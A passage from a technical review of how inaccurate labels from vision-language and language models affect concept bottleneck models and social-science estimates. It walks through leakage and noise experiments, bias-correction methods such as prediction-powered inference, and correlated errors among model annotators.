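| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
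| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| **CUB** | | | | | |
| Standard CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| LLaVA baseline | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On Shapes3D, Label-free CBM recognises red pills almost as well as the standard CBM, with an F1 of 0.96 against 0.99, but its concept AUC is 0.31 against 0.99. Its final answers are also nearly as good as the standard CBM's on CUB and better on CelebA, but its concepts are much worse on both. VLG-CBM has by far the best concepts of the four model-supervised students on CUB but names the species less accurately than Label-free CBM, so a developer who chose between the two by final accuracy would get the worse explanations.

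The paper's abstract states that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but the results contradict this for two of the three quality measures. Across 75 trained models, the rank correlation of concept AUC is 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity. Their very small p-values overstate the evidence, because the 75 models are 15 combinations of model and dataset trained five times each, and repeated runs barely differ. Even so, less accurate concepts in these tests were usually also less disentangled and more impure. Final accuracy did not track concept accuracy.

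Label-free CBM, which is trained to imitate CLIP's concept scores, was about as accurate as CLIP itself, so training did not correct CLIP's errors or add many new ones. The published version reports concept AUCs of 0.30 for CLIP's annotations and 0.31 for Label-free CBM on Shapes3D, 0.38 and 0.41 on CelebA, and 0.25 for both on CUB.

### Why are so many concept AUCs below one half?

Mean ROC area across concepts is a common measure of concept accuracy, according to PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*. Guessing gives 0.5. An average of 0.25 would mean that Label-free CBM usually ranks birds without a feature above birds with it, and reversing all its scores would raise the average to 0.75. Nothing else in the results suggests such a consistent reversal.

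For annotators that answer only yes or no, such as LLaVA, the area under the ROC curve equals macro recall, the average of recall for "present" and recall for "absent". LLaVA's macro recall is 0.67 on CelebA and 0.66 on CUB, but its reported AUCs are 0.54 and 0.74. These AUCs are therefore not ROC areas, unless Debole and colleagues calculated the two measures on very different images or averaged recall in an unusual way.

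The reported scores may be areas under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision for "present" against recall. Random guessing would then score about the share of images that have the concept. If LLaVA finds 32% of the present concepts on CUB with no false positives, as in the earlier calculation, this area is about 0.73, close to the reported 0.74. The match is worse for Grounding DINO, which should get about 0.92 but has a reported score of 0.98, so it is still unclear whether the scores are these areas.

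If the explanation is right, the low scores are bad but plausible. Exactly five of the 42 concepts are true of every Shapes3D scene, so guessing would average about 0.12. Label-free CBM's 0.31 is then clearly better than guessing, and the LLaVA baseline's 0.17 is only slightly better. Scores can still be compared between models on the same dataset, including 0.31 and 0.99, but not between datasets, because the score for guessing depends on how common the concepts are.

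### How can bad concepts give good answers?

A red pill simply combines two concepts, "red object" and "pill shaped object". But the final layer can use any information in the 42 scores, whatever their names.

Label-free CBM makes this easy, because its concept extractor is a single linear layer on top of an existing image encoder. If u is the image vector, the concept scores are W_c u, where W_c is a matrix of weights. The final layer multiplies these by a second matrix, W_f, so the scores for the possible answers are

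W_f W_c u = W u

where W is the product of the two matrices. The whole model is therefore one linear classifier on the image vector. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. They gave linear CBMs concept lists made of random strings, such as "yeoxs", or terms from Roman law. The models were still more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

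Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that the concept layer is mathematically redundant goes slightly too far when there are fewer concepts than entries in the image vector. The 42 scores for Shapes3D capture at most 42 directions of CLIP's 768-dimensional space, and a classifier that needs some other direction can't be built from them. But a yes/no question needs only one direction, which 42 scores will often approximate well. A longer list makes a good approximation even more likely. This fits the results on CUB, where Debole and colleagues got lower accuracy with 112 concepts than the original papers did with 723 for VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 for LaBo. Debole and colleagues suspect that larger bottlenecks simply let more information through.

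The CUB results also show how much of the accuracy comes from the image encoder. Label-free CBM and LaBo both have a concept AUC of 0.25, but Label-free CBM has an F1 of 0.68 and LaBo has 0.27. Debole and colleagues used an encoder already trained to identify CUB's species for Label-free CBM, and ordinary CLIP for LaBo. They attribute LaBo's poor result to this difference. Label-free CBM's concept layer could pass along much of the species information in its encoder, labelled as 112 bird features.

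### Three proposed repairs

Tapli and colleagues propose a concept extractor with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the layers no longer multiply out to a single matrix. They argue that this forces predictions to pass through the concepts. But a ReLU can't guarantee that a score measures what its name suggests, because the extractor still learns to reproduce scores from a vision-language model, and those scores can contain information about the class whatever the concepts are called.

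Their second proposal is to measure whether a list of concepts suits a dataset before training anything. They standardise the vision-language model's scores, convert each image's scores into probabilities p_j that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

Low entropy means a few concepts score much higher than the rest. With four concepts, scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give an entropy of 0.53, while four equal scores give 1.39, the maximum. One version averages the entropy over images. Another averages the scores within each class before computing the entropy, so a list gets a good result only if its concepts pick out particular classes.

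This check should catch random strings, because the model doesn't respond strongly to them. But it doesn't test whether a strong response is correct. For example, a "yellow eyebrow" score that actually responds to fence posts would still look selective and well suited to the task.

To raise accuracy, the third proposal trains an ordinary linear classifier on the image vectors without any concepts, then trains the CBM's final layer to imitate that classifier's outputs. This may well improve the answers, but it also rewards the final layer for finding whatever information the classifier used, including information that should not be in the concepts.

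Tapli and colleagues also make a simpler recommendation, which may be the most useful one, that every CBM evaluation include a run with irrelevant concepts. If accuracy hardly falls when "striped breast" is replaced with "jurisprudentes", the original accuracy was not evidence that the concepts mattered.

### What the leakage scores can and can't detect

Debole and colleagues tested their leakage measure on simulated data. They generated 16 random concepts, four of which determined a yes/no answer, and then made several versions of the concepts a student might learn. Leakage was 0.02 when they replaced the concepts with random numbers and 0.001 when they added independent noise. It was between 0.58 and 0.96 when they built the answer into every concept, depending on how much noise obscured it. Mixing the concepts with one another gave a leakage of about 0.6, because information from the four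 relevant concepts spread to the other twelve.

The measure therefore works as intended in a simple case. On the real datasets, its highest value is 0.99, for the LLaVA baseline on CelebA, which means that even the attributes that should be least related to gender predicted it almost perfectly. The prompt is a likely reason. According to the 2025 preprint by Debole and colleagues, it gave LLaVA the class of each training image before asking about a concept. On CelebA the class is the person's gender, so LLaVA was given the gender before it answered questions about lipstick or neckties. Where the image left the answer uncertain, LLaVA could answer with what is typical of men or women, and the student would then learn to predict gender in place of the 39 attributes.

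The other scores on CelebA fit this explanation. VLG-CBM, whose usual procedure also depends on the class, has a leakage of 0.92. LaBo and Label-free CBM use CLIP, which receives no class name, and their leakage is lower, at 0.42 and 0.53. The standard CBM uses human labels and still has a leakage of 0.41, with "big lips" and "bald" leaking the most.

On CUB, leakage is 0.02 or less for every model-supervised student, but this is weak evidence about the quality of their concepts. CUB's human labels almost completely determine a bird's species. No student comes close to that accuracy, so a student's scores usually predict the species worse than the human labels do, and the measure counts leakage as zero whenever that happens. Debole and colleagues warn that models with inaccurate answers will get low leakage scores for this reason. On CUB, the rank correlation between answer F1 and leakage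 is 0.97. The first step of the calculation is also doubtful here, because it correlates each concept with a species number, and the result depends on how the species were numbered.

Label-free CBM identifies species with an F1 of 0.68 from concepts with an AUC of 0.25. It must therefore be using information that the concept names don't describe, although its leakage score is 0.01.

### What happens when the errors are random?

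In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) instead started with good concept labels and flipped each one in the training data with a fixed probability, independently of the others. They trained standard CBMs on CUB and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs with labelled attributes. The table shows the results for CUB.

| Concept labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
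|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

For other noise levels, the paper reports that species accuracy falls by 16.6% with a tenth of the labels flipped and by 51% with three tenths flipped, but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. Elsewhere it uses the percent sign for points, calling the fall in concept accuracy from 96.5% to 85.4% an 11.1% drop. But the table suggests that the 16.6% and 51% are relative. If so, accuracy goes from 74.3% to 62.0%, 50.4%, 36.4% and 4.0% as the noise rises in steps of ten points, a smooth decline until the last step. If they are points, it goes from 74.3% to 57.7%, 50.4%, 23.3% and 4.0%, and the decline slows oddly in the middle.

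Accuracy on AwA2 was more robust. Flipping 30% of the labels reduced it by 9.4%, from 86.5% to about 77% if the drop is in percentage points or 78% if it is relative. But flipping 40% reduced it to 41.9%.

The last column of the table shows that correcting concepts after training does not fully repair a model trained on noisy labels. At 40% noise, even if a user corrects all 112 concepts on every photograph, the model is less accurate than one trained on clean labels and given no corrections. The final layer has learned the wrong weights, so it makes wrong predictions from correct concepts. Park and colleagues also simulated users who made mistakes in their corrections, and these mistakes harmed models trained on noisy labels more.

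### Why noise in concepts costs more than noise in answers

Park and colleagues also randomly changed the species labels, both on their own and together with the concepts. Noise in the concepts alone did almost as much damage as noise in both, so the noise in the species labels added little.

Part of the reason is that each photograph has one species label but 112 concept labels, so the same error rate affects many more photographs when it applies to concepts. If 10% of species labels are wrong, nine photographs in ten still have the right one. At the same error rate, a photograph has about 11 wrong concept labels on average, and fewer than one photograph in 100,000 has none if the errors are independent.

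The amount of data matters too. Independent label flips leave the best classifier unchanged, but at 40% noise a student model needs about 25 times as many labels to find it. CUB has about 24 training photographs per species. AwA2 has many more per class, which may be why it was affected less.

Noise also damages some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average for all concepts. About 23% of the concepts are susceptible. At 40% noise, their accuracy is 39.6%, while that of the remaining concepts is 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influence the prediction are all susceptible.

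Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous in meaning, but another explanation fits the numbers at least as well. Most concepts are absent from most birds. Flipping 40% of the labels makes a rare concept look nearly as common as any other, but the share of "present" labels usually stays somewhat below one half, so a model trained on these labels that can't tell the birds apart will always answer "absent". That answer is wrong only for the few concepts a species has, which are also the ones that best identify it and so would be among the most influential. If this is correct, a concept accuracy of 85% is close to what a model could get by always answering "absent".

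### Training for flat minima

To reduce the damage, Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest, calculates the update there, and applies that update to the original weights. Memorising individual wrong labels tends to require finely tuned weights, which this method discourages.

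| Concept labels flipped | CUB, ordinary training | CUB, sharpness-aware | AwA2, ordinary training | AwA2, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

The method helps in every case, but on CUB it helps most when there is no noise. At 20% noise, it recovers 3.9 of the 24 points lost to noise. It looks more like a generally better way to train these models than a specific fix for bad labels, although on AwA2 the gains do grow with the noise.

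Their second remedy, for when the model is in use, is to have a person with limited time start by checking the concepts with predicted probabilities near one half. The model is least certain about these, and susceptible concepts tend to be among them. This makes better use of each correction, but it can't raise accuracy above the limits in the earlier table, because even correcting every concept leaves the final layer's wrong weights in place.

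### Random flips are a poor imitation of a model's errors

Park and colleagues' flips are random, while an annotator model's errors are mostly systematic. Random flips contain no information about the species, so they make the concepts less useful and the final accuracy collapses. Developers usually watch that figure, so they would at least notice the problem. CLIP's scores for a bird's features are often wrong, but they are a fixed function of the photograph, so a linear layer can still use them to recognise the bird. That is how Label-free CBM can reach an F1 of 0.68 on CUB with a concept AUC of 0.25. The two experiments use different encoders and training methods, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but a study of random noise will overstate the harm to a VLM-CBM's answers and may understate the harm to its explanations.

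It may also make uncertainty look like a better guide to which concepts need correcting than it is. A unit that has learned to detect fence posts under the name "yellow eyebrow" can give very confident predictions whenever a fence post appears. Ranking concepts by uncertainty would put that unit near the bottom of the list, so the person making corrections might never reach it.

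## Can conclusions rest on labels written by language models?

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts and then treat the labels as data. They compare how often a label occurs in two groups, or fit a regression, and publish a conclusion, for example that one party's supporters post more insults than another's. Such estimates can be badly wrong even when most of the labels are right.

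Suppose 30% of the posts in each of two groups contain an insult. The annotator model correctly labels 90% of these posts in both groups, but it also mislabels as insulting 5% of the posts without insults from group A and 15% of those from group B, perhaps because group B uses slang that resembles insults.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with an insult | 30% | 30% |
| Posts correctly labelled as insulting | 27% | 27% |
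| Posts wrongly labelled as insulting | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Measured rate | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Correct labels | 93.5% | 86.5% |

If the groups are equally large, 90% of the labels are correct, but the groups appear to differ by 7 points even though they don't differ.

If π is the true rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the measured rate is

π r + (1 − π) f = f + (r − f) π

When r and f are the same in both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (r − f). Equal error rates shrink a real gap but can't create one. Unequal rates can create a false gap, or hide or reverse a real one. If only 20% of group B's posts contained an insult, its measured rate would be 30.0%, and a real gap of 10 points would almost disappear.

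A larger collection makes the false result more convincing. With 100 posts per group, a gap of 7 points could easily arise by chance. With 500 it is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), and with 10,000 hardly anyone would doubt it. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the annotator's mistakes, so adding posts narrows it around the wrong number.

False positive rates can differ between two groups even if the annotator has no bias against either. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 tasks and found that the models tend to favour certain answers whatever the input. This preference probably matters most when a text leaves the answer uncertain. If one group's posts are harder to interpret, a general preference for "yes" will produce more false positives for that group.

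### Accurate annotators, opposite conclusions

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study with 10,000 patients. An annotator decides from each patient's notes whether the patient had a bad reaction, and a logistic regression then estimates the drug's effect on reactions. The true coefficient is 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
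| Misses 25% of reactions in patients on the drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in patients on the drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second annotator makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the third makes it look more dangerous. Their accuracy is nearly identical, so a researcher can't use it to determine which way the estimate is wrong, or by how much. The random annotator also biases the estimate. Random flips leave the best classifier unchanged, but they pull an estimated effect towards zero, and more data doesn't remove this bias.

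### Refugees, hosts and their children

An early study, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), found uneven errors of this kind in real interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the 2,407 interviews. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 applied 19 of the same labels, such as "religious aspiration", to each question and answer.

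They then ran a regression for each label to see whether a model's errors were related to the respondent's characteristics, including refugee status, sex and education. For many of the labels they were. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels failed the same test on only one label in 19, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% level. (All three researchers had helped to develop this alternative.)

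GPT-3.5's labels were 90.9% accurate, close to the figure in the example above, but they still changed the findings. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5's. The sociologists' labels also showed that refugees were more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their child. With GPT-3.5's labels, the coefficient for refugees became negative and was no longer significant. GPT-3.5's labels also produced a new result, that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy.

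Translation may partly explain the uneven errors. The models worked from English machine translations of Bengali transcripts, and the interviews held in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali. These models are now very old, so the study is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it occurs today.

### How often is the conclusion wrong?

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is a large-scale study measuring wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings. Its title adapts the term "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result, but "hacking" here also covers errors that nobody intended.

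Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets, such as judging the ideology of party manifestos or the stance of tweets. Eighteen models labelled the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one of two groups of texts from the same task, for instance whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels gave a different result from the human labels, either in whether the difference was significant or in its direction.

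| Source of the labels | Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | Misses a difference | Reverses a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. With this weighting, the strongest models lead to a wrong conclusion about one time in three on average. This is not an estimate of the share of published findings that are wrong, because that share depends on which hypotheses researchers test.

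GPT-4o's labels produced false differences more than three times as often as random labels did. Errors unrelated to the groups would rarely produce so many, which suggests that the errors often vary between groups. Two features of the design may exaggerate the problem. First, a difference with p = 0.06 in the human labels counts as no difference, but changing a few labels can push it below 0.05. The rate of false differences was close to 70% for hypotheses near that threshold. Second, just over half of the hypotheses divided the texts by keyword, such as whether they contain "economy". The keyword itself can affect an annotator's labels, so errors may differ more between these groups than between, say, male and female authors.

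The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology, factuality and the framing of issues. Better labels reduced the risk, but on one task, labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk, so a task that people find easy isn't necessarily safe to automate.

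Careful prompting gave little protection against wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to predict wrong conclusions, and prompt style accounted for about 0.1% of the variation that the regression explained. A better prompt can also make the labels more accurate, which the regression counts separately, but accuracy accounted for only 7.7% of the explained variation. All the predictors together explained just 15% of the total variation, so researchers have little basis for guessing which of their own conclusions will fail.

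Even when GPT-4o's labels revealed a real difference, its estimated size was off by 40% on average, and only 2.7% of the estimates were within 10% of the size in the human labels.

Someone who wants a significant result can nearly always get one by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This partly reflects the number of attempts, because 18 models with five prompts make 90 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 99% chance of at least one. With only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a significant difference for 69.7% of these hypotheses.

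### Does a newer model settle the question?

Current models may do better than GPT-4o, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk for Llama by only 5 points, and the estimated size of an effect still depends on which recent model labels the data. Yang and Wang reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in American primary schools. When trained raters scored the pupils' essays, the programme had an effect of 0.44 on essays about social studies. Yang and Wang replaced the raters with eight language models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-3-27B. Every model's scores showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

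Scoring noise could explain why all eight estimates are too low. If the effects are in standard deviations, as is usual, noise shrinks them in proportion to the correlation between a model's scores and the raters'. Gemma's correlation of 0.65 would shrink an effect of 0.44 to 0.29, but its estimate was 0.35, the highest of the eight. gpt-oss-120b's scores correlated best with the raters', at 0.73, but its estimate was lower than Gemma's. Noise alone should have given gpt-oss-120b the higher estimate, so at least one of the models probably treated the two groups of essays differently.

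In a second reanalysis, the choice of model changed the direction of the finding. The original study had concluded that Russian state television tends to credit officials with good economic news. Some models' labels supported this, while labels from other models suggested that state television is more likely to blame officials for bad news.

### Opposite errors on abusive language

Models can also make opposite mistakes on the same texts. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, label 500 tweets. Humans had labeled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech.

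| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Estimated share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right, but only because its misses and false alarms cancel out at this rate. By the earlier formula, its measured rate is 0.239 + 0.445π. If 20% of one group's tweets and 60% of another's were hateful, its measured rates would be 33% and 51%, a gap of 18 percentage points instead of 40. A researcher who checked only the overall rate would miss this error.

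None of the four prompts that Kotte tried corrected these errors in all three models. On a separate set of tweets about abortion, the one that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of the share opposed from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the true share of 67.5%.

Training may explain the direction of the errors. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser's *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions label too little text as abusive, perhaps because most of their training examples were harmless, while models trained further on human feedback label too much. A survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), notes that the direction of these errors stayed the same across several datasets and prompts. However, Zhang and colleagues tested older models, such as Flan-T5 and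 GPT-3.5, and Kotte's results don't fit the pattern well. Zephyr was trained heavily on preferences between answers, but it missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of the others. Kotte's three models also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Measuring a model's errors on the task at hand is safer than inferring them from its training.

Errors can also be concentrated in one topic. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examined classifiers trained on a language model's labels for TikTok comments about immigration. Comments about border control made up four to five times as large a share of these classifiers' false positives as of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. Leaving the topic out changed the overall score by at most 0.004, because only about 11 test comments were about border control. That is too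 few to be sure of the pattern, but such an error would matter to anyone comparing topics.

### Subtracting the annotator's error

A researcher can keep the cheap labels and correct the estimate. Two closely related methods from 2023 do this, prediction-powered inference, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues. For a simple rate, both work as follows:

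1. The model labels all N texts.
2. The researcher draws n of them at random, and people label these without seeing the model's answers.
3. On the n texts, the average difference between the model's labels and the human ones estimates the model's error.
4. The researcher subtracts this error from the model's rate for the whole collection.

With ŷ for the model's label and y for the human one, both 0 or 1, the corrected rate is

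(1/N) Σ ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

where the first sum covers all the texts and the second only those that people checked.

Suppose groups A and B from the first example have 10,000 posts each, and people check 400 from each group. In a typical sample from group B, they find 120 insults. The model misses 12 of these and wrongly flags 42 harmless posts, so it flags 150 in total. This overstates the rate by 30/400, or 7.5 points, and subtracting that from the model's rate of 37.5% gives a corrected rate of 30.0%. In group A, the model flags 122 posts instead of 120, an error of 0.5 points, and the corrected rate is also 30.0%.

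The error has to be estimated separately in each group, because subtracting the average error of 4 points from both rates would leave the false gap of 7 points unchanged.

Real samples vary by chance, so the corrected estimate is less precise than the uncorrected one appears to be. The table shows the gap each method would produce in a typical case.

| Labels used | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
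|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, 10,000 posts per group | 7.0 points | 5.7 to 8.3 |
| Human labels, 400 posts per group | 0 points | −6.4 to 6.4 |
| Both, with the correction | 0 points | −4.4 to 4.4 |

The correction removes the false gap and gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone, but it can miss real gaps. If the true gap were 5 points, the corrected estimate would fail to reach significance about 40% of the time, and an estimate from the human labels alone would fail about two-thirds of the time.

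### Extending the correction to a regression

Design-based supervised learning replaces each label with a corrected value,

ỹ = ŷ − (R/p)(ŷ − y)

where p is the probability that a text was chosen for checking, and R is 1 if it was chosen and 0 if not. Unchecked texts keep the model's label. In the example p is 0.04, so a harmless post that the model flagged gets the value 1 − 25 = −24 if people checked it. That makes no sense for a single post, but each checked post stands for 25 posts, and the average over the whole group is the corrected rate. Using these values as the outcome in a linear regression corrects its coefficients too.

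Baumann and colleagues explain that this correction works however biased the model's labels are, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of being checked and no chance is zero. Researchers can therefore check more of the texts that the model flagged if they record the probabilities, but picking interesting cases by hand breaks the method. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend a checked set that is balanced across the labels. Such a set is useful for testing a model, but researchers would need these probabilities to use it for a correction.

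The correction also relies on the human labels being correct. If people overlook the same sarcastic insults as the model, subtracting the difference between their labels doesn't remove that error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) covers this problem.

### When is the correction worth using?

For a rare label, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone, because its uncertainty depends mostly on how much the model's errors vary, and these can vary more than the labels themselves. If a label applies to 2% of texts and the model is the earlier annotator with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the simple correction has about 2.5 times the variance of the estimate from human labels alone. This loss of precision is equivalent to discarding 60% of the human labels.

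Giving the model's labels less weight solves this. If λ is a weight between 0 and 1, the estimate becomes

(λ/N) Σ ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σ (λ ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. In the rare-label example the best weight is about 0.27, and the model's labels then help about as much as 30% more human labels would. Confidence-driven inference, another method that Baumann and colleagues tested, learns such a weight from the data. It also has people label the texts that the model is most likely to get wrong.

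Keeping the model's probabilities may also help, because a label of "insult" doesn't distinguish a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.99. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that the choice between full probabilities and single labels can materially affect how precise the corrected estimate is.

### Twenty-one ways to use human labels

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 strategies for using a limited number of human labels. They varied how they chose texts to check, which language model they used, and what they did with the human labels. The last choice mattered most.

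Mixing human labels for the checked texts with the model's labels for the rest produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Using 100 human labels alone produced them around 10% of the time. Confidence-driven inference lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it significantly. But the corrected methods missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. Much of the mixture's apparent advantage comes from treating thousands of uncertain labels as certain, which leads to more reported differences whether or not they exist.

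With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the language model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. This is surprising, since the correction should add information when the model's labels are reasonably good. The small size of the datasets may be part of the reason. In at least seven of the tasks, 1,000 labels would cover between 41% and 63% of the texts, leaving few for the model's labels to help with. A researcher with a million texts and a fairly accurate model has more to gain from the correction.

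Baumann and colleagues suggest using the uncorrected mixture when missing a real effect is the greater danger, such as in replications. But a researcher who can afford 1,000 human labels would do better to test those labels alone and relax the significance threshold, say from 0.05 to 0.10. In their own results, human labels alone gave the fewest false differences at every rate of missed real differences when the threshold was varied.

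## How can the errors be found and reduced?

Correcting an estimate doesn't correct the individual labels, and a student model learns from those labels. Anyone who wants to train on them has to find the wrong ones. The clues that are easiest to get are the annotator's confidence and its answers when someone repeats the question.

### Confidence and repeated answers

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, so the label "striped" might get 0.55 or 0.99. These probabilities are calibrated if about 80% of the labels with a probability of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other values. If the model is calibrated, people can check the labels below some cut-off and accept the rest. CLIP's cosine scores are not probabilities, and converting them into calibrated probabilities requires some human labels.

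An annotator's confidence is not a reliable way to find errors caused by a shortcut, because it can be highest when the misleading cue is clearly present.

Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer has a similar weakness. This removes most random mistakes, but a systematic error usually recurs, so the wrong label looks consistent.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines such repeated wrong answers in language models. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but consistent ones stayed as common or became more common. All four types of detection method tested were poor at detecting consistent errors. Different models often had different consistent errors, so the paper proposes a detector that also uses the internal activations of a second model. This worked much better in three model families, but providers of commercial models usually don't give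 access to activations.

### How much is agreement worth?

A simpler use of other models is to let them vote. Suppose three annotators each answer yes or no and are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The vote has cut the error rate nearly in half. If the errors always coincide, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the two extra annotators don't reduce the error rate. The table also includes two cases in between. In both, the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of 0.375.

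| How the errors overlap | Majority wrong | Unanimous labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| All three give one shared answer on 37.5% of photographs, and err independently on the rest | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Exactly two annotators err together, a different pair on each tenth of three-tenths of the photographs | 30.0% | 0% |
| Always coincide | 20.0% | 20.0% |

A vote among annotators can be less accurate than a single annotator, and the correlation between pairs of annotators doesn't determine how much less accurate. Finding out whether the vote is worse, and by how much, requires correct labels.

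Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

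Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture. They suggest that newer models may be converging. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the similarity, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same error. The fewer real errors a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from the key.

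### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, their effective number of votes is

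k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. By the same formula, ten people sampled from the 100 would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. The formula measures how much averaging reduces random variation, so the result doesn't imply that the panel is as accurate as two independent models.

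The panel of nine was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, which probably raised these error rates. However, the effective number of votes was also only 2.0 on a task with more clear-cut answers.

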